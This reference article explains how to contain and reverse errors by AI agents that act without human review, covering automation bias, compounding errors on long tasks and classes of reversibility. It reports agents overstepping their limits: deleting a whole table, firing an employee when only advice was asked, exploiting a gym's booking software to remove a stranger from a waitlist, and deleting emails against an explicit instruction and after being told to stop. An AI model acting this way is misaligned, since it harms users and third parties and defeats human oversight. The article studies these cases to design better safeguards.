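# Containing and reversing the errors of AI agents that act without a person in between

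## What a person between an AI's output and the world contributes

A language model on its own produces text. With tools, it can also edit files, pay invoices and send messages, so its mistakes can take effect without anyone reading them first. Engineers limit the damage partly by *containment*, restricting how far the effects of an error can spread, and partly by making errors reversible. Both matter much more for systems that act than for systems that advise.

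Suppose an engineer asks a model to remove one customer's test records from a company database. The model writes a deletion command but omits the condition that restricts it to that customer, so running it would empty the whole table. If the command appears as text in a chat window, the engineer reads it, sees the gap and asks for a corrected version, losing half a minute. If the model has a live connection to the database, it runs the same command and empties the table before anyone has read the command. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a similar case from a catalogue of failures by Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent deletes an entire table after a user asks it to "get rid of" a specific record.

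The model in the chat window is an *advisory system*: its output changes nothing until a person acts on it. The model with the live connection is an *agent*, an AI system with tools that change things outside the conversation, such as files, accounts or messages. The engineer provides *human mediation* when she can reject, correct or delay an output before it takes effect. The *commit* is the moment a change becomes lasting or visible to others. A person always makes the commit with an advisory system, but an agent can make it alone. Some commits have an *external effect*, meaning a result outside the operator's own systems, such as a sent email or a payment. An action is *reversible* if the agent or its operator can fully restore the earlier state, and *irreversible* if nobody can restore that state or offset the action's effects without unacceptable expense or effort.

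### More than a proofreader

Most obviously, the engineer can reject the command. If a model is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, and the person accepts a fraction *a* of its wrong outputs, then errors take effect at a rate of *e* × *a*. For an agent that nobody checks, the rate is *e*. The share of errors that the check stops therefore depends entirely on *a*, and the experiments described below found values of *a* across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

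A person who runs an AI's commands by hand also adds a delay. Between reading a command and running it, she may go to lunch, hear from a colleague that last night's backup failed, or learn that the customer wants the records after all. The delay helps regardless of her skill at spotting bad commands. Even if a command looked fine when she read it, information that nobody had then may arrive before she runs it.

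A person also works slowly, which limits how many errors take effect before anyone notices. If a system carries out *r* operations an hour with an error rate of *e*, and errors go unnoticed for *d* hours (the *detection delay*), about *r* × *e* × *d* wrong operations will have taken effect. With invented but plausible numbers, an agent that runs 1,200 operations an hour with a 1% error rate will have made about 12 wrong changes after one unwatched hour. A person doing 20 operations an hour with the same error rate will most likely have made none. This calculation treats errors as independent, which is generous to the agent because later steps often build on earlier ones.

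The last thing the person contributes is limited authority. Her account may not permit deletions in the live database, or company policy may require a second signature. She could also lose her job, and she has some sense of what her employer would object to. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited vulnerabilities in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. He had not authorised any of that. If an advisory system had proposed the same plan, he might well have lacked the skill to carry it out, and he might have balked at removing a stranger from the list.

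In practice, a system can preserve some of these contributions without the others. An agent that asks permission before each command lets the user reject it, but once she clicks "approve" the agent works at machine speed with whatever credentials it holds. An instruction to ask first can be an even weaker safeguard. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through her email, suggest deletions and do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a secondhand account that draws on her own posts, the agent began deleting anyway, apparently because the rule dropped out of the model's working memory as it compressed a large inbox. It continued after she told it to stop, and she could not halt it from her phone, so she had to rush to the computer it was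 running on. She had asked only for suggestions, but the agent had full power to delete and worked faster than she could reach the computer.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it.

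Karnofsky reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one line of a program. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including *A*'s likely results and the next-best actions, while an agent executes *A*. Karnofsky argued that programmers can choose the summary over the execution wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and he thought this would make even a very capable system far safer.

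Karnofsky's main concern was deception. He argued that a program with no overarching goal has no reason to trick its user. He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he spent little time on this, presumably because a person would be looking at the list. That person is the only safeguard against ordinary errors, yet when discussing how a tool could collect its own data, Karnofsky suggested that programmers might let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended.

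Several commenters under the post replied that people would build agents regardless, since a tool is easy to convert into an agent and agents are faster and more useful. The title of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* states the same objection. The objectors seem right about what people would build, but this doesn't refute Karnofsky's safety argument, which concerned what is lost when an AI acts instead of giving a person a summary.

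The person's contribution can also be lost by degrees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without user involvement, and it sorts designs by five roles that the user can take. On this view, autonomy is a design choice separate from the model's capability, so a developer can make a very capable model wait for permission or give a mediocre one free access to a company's servers.

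Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian draw the same contrast for current systems, based on the effects of a failure. In a conversation, failure is *informational*, meaning that the model states something false or misunderstands a question but nothing outside the conversation changes. When the model uses tools, failure is *operational*, and its effects persist after the conversation ends. They note that many actions are irreversible and that uncertainty compounds from step to step, but the property most relevant to mediation is that the decision to proceed is invisible. An agent that lacks a piece of information may guess and carry on, leaving no record of the guess and, as they put it, "no moment at which a human could have intervened", whereas someone reading a written answer would at least see the guess.

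They also cite another example from Microsoft's catalogue, a human-resources agent that fires an employee when the user had asked only for advice on managing underperformance. The user believed she was using an advisory system, but it had the power to fire people.

### People act on bad advice too

Users often miss errors in an AI's output. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian are therefore a little optimistic when they describe conversational failures as visible and recoverable because the user reads the output, notices the error and discards it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Research on this bias in aviation and similar settings has found that people overlook problems the system failed to flag and act on incorrect advice.

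*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured the second form. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had told the model to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate model persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%, so they did not trust the accurate model more. The questions were hard enough that a separate group of students averaged 47%, about what guessing would give, whereas an engineer reading a command for her own database knows far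 more about what she is judging.

Experience protects people only in part from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers simulated the product and set its error rate themselves, so the figures are little guide to how often this happens in a working clinic.

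Training in AI literacy doesn't obviously stop people from being misled by an AI's errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose suggestions were sound, even though consulting ChatGPT was optional.

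Other evidence points the opposite way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the United States Military Academy and found that the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. This is also a drawback of mediation, since a person who blocks bad commands will block some good ones. The experiment did not cover problems that people miss because the system gave no warning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Because the tasks differ so much, nobody should apply a value of *a* from one setting to another.

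Being able to reject an agent's output probably helps least when the output contains no plain error. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with a coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned the agent a side in each of four methodological choices where both options were reasonable. Analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if it had no influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that when the agent opposed a preference the analyst had already voiced, the analyst switched in 60% of cases. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Still, 52% of those who answered the closing questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, so a person's approval is weak evidence that they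 weighed the alternatives.

Having a person between an AI's output and the world reduces the rate of harm but does not eliminate it. Even a radiologist who accepts every AI suggestion still works through one mammogram at a time, and her pace and limited authority keep her from accidentally altering a thousand patient records in a morning.

### How often a person is still there

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the fullest public data on this. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public programming interface and had its own model, Claude, classify each one. A tool call is a single request by a model to use a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and about 73% appeared to have a person involved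 in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls in the sample.

Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

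Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which seems fair. But an interruption comes after the agent has started, when some of its changes may already have taken effect.

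These numbers are uncertain. Anthropic's staff checked a selection by hand and found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of involvement as an upper bound. But some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Claude also judged each call in isolation, so an edit to a file would look harmless even if the agent's next step was to publish that file to a live website. Some calls may have been simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades its models ordered ever went through, and it believes many of the most alarming calls were security tests.

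The 0.8% is a share of calls, and the sample is full of long jobs with hundreds of small steps, so the share of jobs that include an irreversible step could be a good deal higher. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. If agents spread into finance or customer service, where a routine step may be a payment or an email to a customer, the figure could rise even if no agent became more reckless.

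Practice has also moved away from manual approval since February. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its main individual and team plans would instead send each action through an automated classifier, which blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission prompts switched off. That figure isn't directly comparable with the February ones, because it measures users' settings rather than the apparent presence of a person. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

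## How errors multiply over a chain of actions

Agents rarely finish a job in one action. An agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database may read the old tables, write a conversion script, run it, compare the results and update every program that uses the data. This could easily take 100 steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened before it, and a single failed step ruins the job. Two steps then both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the 100-step job succeeds only about 37% of the time.

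Agents often read an error message and try again, so assuming that one failed step ruins the job can make the estimated success rate too low. If an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. The estimate can also be too high, because later steps often build on earlier mistakes.

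### Why one mistake leads to another

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how badly errors can multiply in *imitation learning*, where a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. Recordings used to teach a program to drive show how a person steers in the middle of the lane, but they may never show a car with two wheels on the verge. If a small steering error takes the program's car onto the verge, the program has no example to copy. It will probably make another error, which takes it still further from anything in the recordings.

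Let *ε* be the program's error rate in situations that the expert would reach, and *T* the number of steps. In the worst case the program never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at step 1 spoils all *T* steps, a mistake at step 2 spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The probability that the first mistake happens at any given step is about *ε*, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most about *ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or *εT*(*T* + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell's bound is slightly looser, at *εT*², but either way the errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, a program that never recovers gets on average about 5 steps wrong out of 100 and about 19 out of 200. If each mistake affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

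This is an upper bound, and many drivers who drift onto the verge steer back. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon later showed that the growth can become roughly linear again if the expert also demonstrates what to do in the situations the program gets itself into. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, but developers also train agents on the agents' own attempts, so current agents have had some practice at recovering from mistakes.

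### Ord's half-life model

Measuring how success falls as tasks get longer is one way to find out how quickly errors accumulate in practice. METR, a research organisation, gives agents software tasks and times skilled people on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent completes with 50% probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

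The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is the same however far it has got, as with radioactive decay. If *T*50 is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*T*50). This is the *p*ⁿ model with very small steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

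The model also implies that an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since setting 2^(−*t*/*T*50) equal to 0.8 gives *t* = 0.322 × *T*50. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and those ratios, 0.17 to 0.25, are all below Ord's prediction.

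Ord's model was much further off for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. Ord's model would have given an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, it predicts a success rate of 94%, while METR's curve gives 80%.

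### How much of the gap comes from the curve

METR estimates both horizons by fitting a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is then *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), so a flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart.

A steep curve of this kind implies near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on trivial tasks lead the fitting procedure to choose a flatter one. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows the size of this effect for the later Claude Opus 4.6. When the analysis replaced all the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours.

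METR also found that, until March 2026, its code mistakenly included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. This raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to about 20% and generally lowered their 80% horizons. The Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction. Errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people probably also lower the 80% horizon.

For Opus 4.6, the corrected standard curve still gives a ratio of about 0.10. METR also tried several other curves and adjusted them for errors in the human times. Dividing the resulting horizons gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.20, so better fitting might double the ratio, but it would still be below 0.32. METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures because the size of the timing errors is very uncertain.

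The time a task takes a human is also only a rough guide to its difficulty. A commenter on the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* found that the model completed about a quarter of the tasks that take humans 2 to 4 hours, but about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. Most of the shorter tasks were in cybersecurity. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, the model would succeed less often on longer tasks, so the mix of subjects must explain at least some of this pattern.

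In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take 2. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls inside that range, where a slight change in the success rate can shift the horizon by many minutes.

The length of an 80% horizon also depends on how it is defined. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, separates success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a task drawn at random. A METR commenter under the post compared results for a model they took to be Opus 4.5. Moss's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

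### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In January 2026, Hamilton refitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds to Ord's model a number *k* for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. A *k* of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons, which is much closer to METR's figures than 0.32 is.

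Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. A declining hazard rate would be good news for long chains of actions, since an agent that got through the first hour without failing would be less likely to fail in the next. But the Weibull curve fits about as well as METR's, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. His own two models also differ. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, and a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds.

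Another problem with the idea that the hazard falls is that a mix of easy and hard tasks can make it appear to fall even when no single task becomes safer. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 90% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10%. In the first hour, 50% of runs fail. Most of the runs left are on the easier tasks, so only 18% of the remaining runs fail in the second hour. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. METR's tasks do vary in this way. On those that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

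Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves alone cannot distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Repeated runs can distinguish them under certain assumptions. If each task has a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at one task as to succeed once at a task twice as long with the same hazard. Two successes at the shorter task should be less likely than one at the longer task if the hazard falls during the work, and more likely if it rises.

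Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in the main analyses. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested a rising hazard, which compounding errors would produce. In the newer data, this finding depended on the source of the human completion times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed. A rising hazard could also occur because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao is the paper's only author and credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics and code, so the work deserves an independent check. But Zhao argues convincingly that METR's curves don't show that agents become safer the longer they work.

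### Seeing errors and checking every step

Experiments that score each step of the same task avoid comparing easy tasks with hard ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues had language models look up words in a table of numbers and keep a running total, a long but trivial task. The models were given the plan and all the facts, so they could fail only in carrying it out. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors there were in what appeared to be a model's own earlier work, the more errors it made next.

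The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. It resembles the car on the verge, although the cause may be different. A language model learns to continue a text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a transcript full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models also showed the effect, but models that reason at length before answering largely did not. Most current agents use such models, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem for them.

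*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, is the best evidence that long chains of actions need not fail. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The researchers used a fresh call of a language model for each move, which was given the current position but not the history of earlier moves. For each move, they collected answers until one led the others by a set number of votes, and they threw out answers that seemed unreliable, such as those that were too long. The system finished the puzzle without a wrong move.

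Voting works this well because each extra vote of lead the program requires cuts the chance of error by a large factor. Suppose the model gives the right move 99% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise. If the program waits until one move leads by three votes, the wrong move wins about once in a million moves. With a lead of four, it wins about once in 100 million, so a million-move run finishes without an error about 99% of the time.

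However, the puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers supplied a strategy that solves it and every position has one right next move. The calculation also assumes that errors in separate answers are independent. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the old accounts", ten copies of the same model may all make the same wrong guess about which accounts she means, so their agreement wouldn't show that the guess is right. The vote also takes place before each move, so the method prevents errors rather than repairing them.

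### Failing a task and doing damage

A falling success rate doesn't measure how much harm an agent does. METR's agents fail in test environments where nobody depends on the result. An agent that stops halfway through a job and reports an error has failed but may have damaged nothing, while another may complete the job and overwrite a colleague's file on the way. Benchmarks often don't record this difference. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding by Kapoor and colleagues that graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

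Errors build up most easily when they produce no error message. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls these *silent failures*: the action takes effect in the wrong way or place, and nothing signals a problem. In a *clean failure*, the action doesn't take effect, and the agent learns that it has to try something else.

A correct step can make an agent's next step wrong. Suppose an agent reads a program and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but first adds one line at the top of the file. The rest of the file moves down by one line, so the agent overwrites the wrong lines and receives a message that the edit succeeded.

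Althoubi measured how often this happens with different ways of specifying an edit, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi fixed the correct final version of each file in advance, then disturbed the edits, for instance by inserting or deleting lines above the target. After a shift of one line, editing by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files and got none right. Edits that named a function to replace instead replaced a different function with the same name 12.7% of the time, even when nothing had moved.

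Edits that quote the code they are meant to replace were much safer. If the quoted code isn't there, the edit fails and the agent detects the failure. With exact quotation, Althoubi recorded no silent failures, but only 17.6% of the disturbed edits went through. Accepting approximate matches raised that to 97.7% but caused silent failures in 2.3% of single changes and 39% of edits with several parts. A stricter program that refused any doubtful match made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but applied only about half of the disturbed single changes.

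Althoubi created the shifts deliberately, so the 99.1% does not estimate how often working agents corrupt files. Althoubi tested only nine edits from a real model and found nothing wrong with them. An agent that rereads a file before each edit would avoid most of the danger. The experiment also covers only edits that land in the wrong place. An edit with faulty logic in the right place would pass all of these checks.

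Silent failures delay recovery because nobody starts a rollback (a return to an earlier recorded state) until someone notices the error. Meanwhile the agent keeps working, and its later steps may copy the corrupted material elsewhere.

### A formula for lasting harm

The following formula is this reference's own illustration and doesn't come from any study:

lasting harm = actions per minute × detection delay × share of actions affected × harm per action × *u*

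The detection delay is in minutes. The last factor, *u*, is the *unrecoverable share*, the fraction of the harm that remains after people have tried every means of recovery.

If an agent updates customers' addresses at 20 records a minute, writes 5% of them to the wrong customer, and runs for 90 minutes before someone notices, it will have made 1,800 updates, 90 of them wrong. If each wrong address would cost $40 in lost parcels and staff time, the total harm is $3,600. If the staff can avoid three-quarters of that by restoring the old addresses, *u* is 0.25 and the lasting harm is $900.

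Limits on an agent's speed reduce the number of actions per minute, and monitoring shortens the detection delay. Checks before each action, such as Althoubi's, reduce the share of actions affected. A *sandbox*, a computing environment that restricts which files, programs and networks an agent can reach, reduces the harm per action, because a wrong change to a test copy does little damage. *Staged permissions*, which start narrow and widen as the agent proves reliable, also reduce it by keeping an agent with no track record from taking actions that could do serious harm. Snapshots, which are saved copies of an earlier state, reduce *u* by making rollback possible, and refunds and other compensation reduce it when rollback can't. Delaying outgoing messages also reduces *u* if someone finds the error before they are sent.

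The factors affect one another. If nobody notices the wrong addresses for three hours, the agent makes twice as many mistakes, and more parcels will have left the warehouse. If that raises *u* to 0.5, doubling the delay quadruples the lasting harm, to $3,600. The formula works better for many small errors than for one large one. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database in its first minute, noticing sooner won't restore the data.

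## What makes an action reversible

Automated planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions to reach a goal, has an exact definition of reversibility. Planners describe each state of the world as a set of facts, such as "invoice 212 is unpaid". Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. An action is reversible in a given state if some sequence of available actions leads from the resulting state back to the original one. In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues give the example of loading a package onto a truck, which an agent can undo by unloading it from the same truck at the same place.

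The correct way to undo an action may depend on the state before it. Suppose one command marks an invoice as paid, whatever its status was before, and another marks it as unpaid. Running the second command undoes the first if the invoice was originally unpaid, but if it was already paid, the correct undo is to do nothing. The definition counts the first command as reversible in both cases, but the invoice ends up marked as paid either way, so someone who sees only the result can't tell which undo is right.

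Morak and colleagues call an action *uniformly* reversible if one fixed undo sequence works wherever the action does. For this to hold in every state, the action and its undo sequence must involve only facts specified by the action's preconditions. A command that runs only on unpaid invoices meets this requirement if its undo changes only the invoice's status, because the precondition guarantees that the invoice was unpaid. A command that overwrites a price does not meet it, because the command can run whatever the old price was.

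Finding a way to undo an action can be as hard as any other planning problem. Morak and colleagues show this by taking an arbitrary planning task and adding two actions, one that leads from an artificial starting point into the task and one that leads from the task's goal back to that starting point. An agent can then reverse the first added action only if it can solve the whole task. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a general type of action is reversible under given conditions, although one can when the list of objects is fixed.

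### What the definition leaves out

The planning definition requires only that a way back exists. Someone still has to know the way, have permission to take it and act before the change has consequences elsewhere. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- The earlier state is on record in full, either in a version history or in a copy saved before the action.
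- The agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log might contain an invoice's old status, but an agent that can read the log may not have permission to edit the accounts.

Disclosure is the hardest effect to reverse. Suppose an agent changes a salary spreadsheet's settings so that anyone with the link can open it. The agent can restore the old settings in a second, because they are on record. But if a journalist opened the file in the meantime, she still knows the salaries. Restoring a backup doesn't help either, because no data was lost.

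The planning definition would correctly classify this change as irreversible if the list of facts included "the journalist knows the salaries", because no action available to the agent deletes that fact. But most software tracks files and settings, not who has learned what, so comparing the spreadsheet before and after would suggest a full recovery.

### Classes R0 to R4

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes by what recovery would take. The examples below come from Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, and SQLite, a small database program. In Git, a user first *stages* the changes she wants in the next version and then saves that version.

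| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Displaying the staged changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Saving a version in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
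| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Resetting Git's staging area | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Running a query that changes a database | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi ran these tools on small test projects to see whether the labels were accurate. Undoing an ordinary Git version restored everything they measured. In the middle of a merge, which combines two lines of work, the same undo command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way. So the R1 label needs a condition, at least for that undo command.

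Deleting a newly created table usually returned the database to its earlier state. But if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite left behind an empty internal table, which is probably harmless but means the restoration wasn't exact. Resetting Git's staging area doesn't change the files, but it can lose what the user had staged. If she staged one version of a file and then kept editing it, staging the file again picks up the newer text. The database query tool makes each change final before it returns a result, so the usual command for cancelling unfinished changes can't undo it.

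An action with several effects has the same class as its worst effect, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. A person can still authorise an R4 action.

R3 is the least clearly defined class. It includes recoveries that need a person and, by policy, changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things. Whether an action belongs in R3 also depends on whose authority counts. If an agent deletes an account that only an administrator can restore, the company can reverse the deletion but the agent cannot.

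### What an agent believes and what it has changed

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. *Reversible* actions, such as creating a file, have an exact inverse. *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can leave things in an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a ticket for a fee. *Irreversible* actions, such as a settled payment, have no practical remedy. "Idempotent" is an unfortunate name, since programmers normally use it for any action that has no further effect when repeated. That includes actions that change something outside the agent, such as deleting a file.

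Zhai and colleagues also distinguish the agent's *epistemic state* from the *world state*. The epistemic state is the agent's working memory, including its plans and whatever it has read. The world state covers its effects on everything else. Erasing the latest part of the working memory always restores the earlier epistemic state but doesn't change the world state. If an agent misreads a date, plans a party for the wrong day and emails 40 guests, erasing the misreading doesn't unsend the emails. It may even make matters worse, because the agent no longer remembers sending them.

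The two classifications differ on email. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time fairly well, but it can't undo sending a confidential contract to a competitor. A program that classifies tools often can't determine what a message reveals, so R4 seems the safer default, although it means stopping the agent before every routine email.

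Zhai and colleagues designed their classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working. Their program finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates where it can and plans again from there. They compared this with starting over, using the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tasks such as planning an event. Their method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. A separate copy of the same model rated the results at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference too small to show which method did better. Agents that knew the revised request from the beginning scored 3.79.

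The test was fairly easy for the method, because the user always changed her mind right after the first action that the agent couldn't simply undo. The agent therefore rarely had to compensate for more than one such action. It would have much more to repair if the user changed her mind after invitations had gone out and a deposit had cleared.

### One command, several classes

A command that deletes a customer's file can be R1 if the operator has just saved a snapshot and the agent can write the file back. Without a snapshot, it is R4. Waghmare and Sufi allow the lower class only once the system has confirmed that the snapshot exists. In their tests on text files, the system classed edits as R4 and withheld them whenever the snapshot was unavailable. A snapshot can restore only what it contains, so if the deletion automatically sends the customer an email saying that her account is closed,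 restoring the file won't unsend the email.

The class also depends on a call's *arguments*, the details the agent passes to the tool. The same database tool may read or delete records, depending on the query. Simple rules for telling reads from changes can fail, because a query that begins with SELECT, the standard word for reading data, may call a function that changes something. In Waghmare and Sufi's review of tool ratings, an AI assistant rated a tool for searching web pages R0 and overlooked an option to write output to a file.

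Recovery usually gets harder over time. A deleted file may stay in a recycle bin for 30 days and then disappear. Other people may also build on the changed state. When Waghmare and Sufi simulated a colleague editing a file after the agent had changed it, restoring the whole snapshot brought back the original text exactly but erased the colleague's work. Under the planning definition, that would be a complete success, because the file is back in its earlier state.

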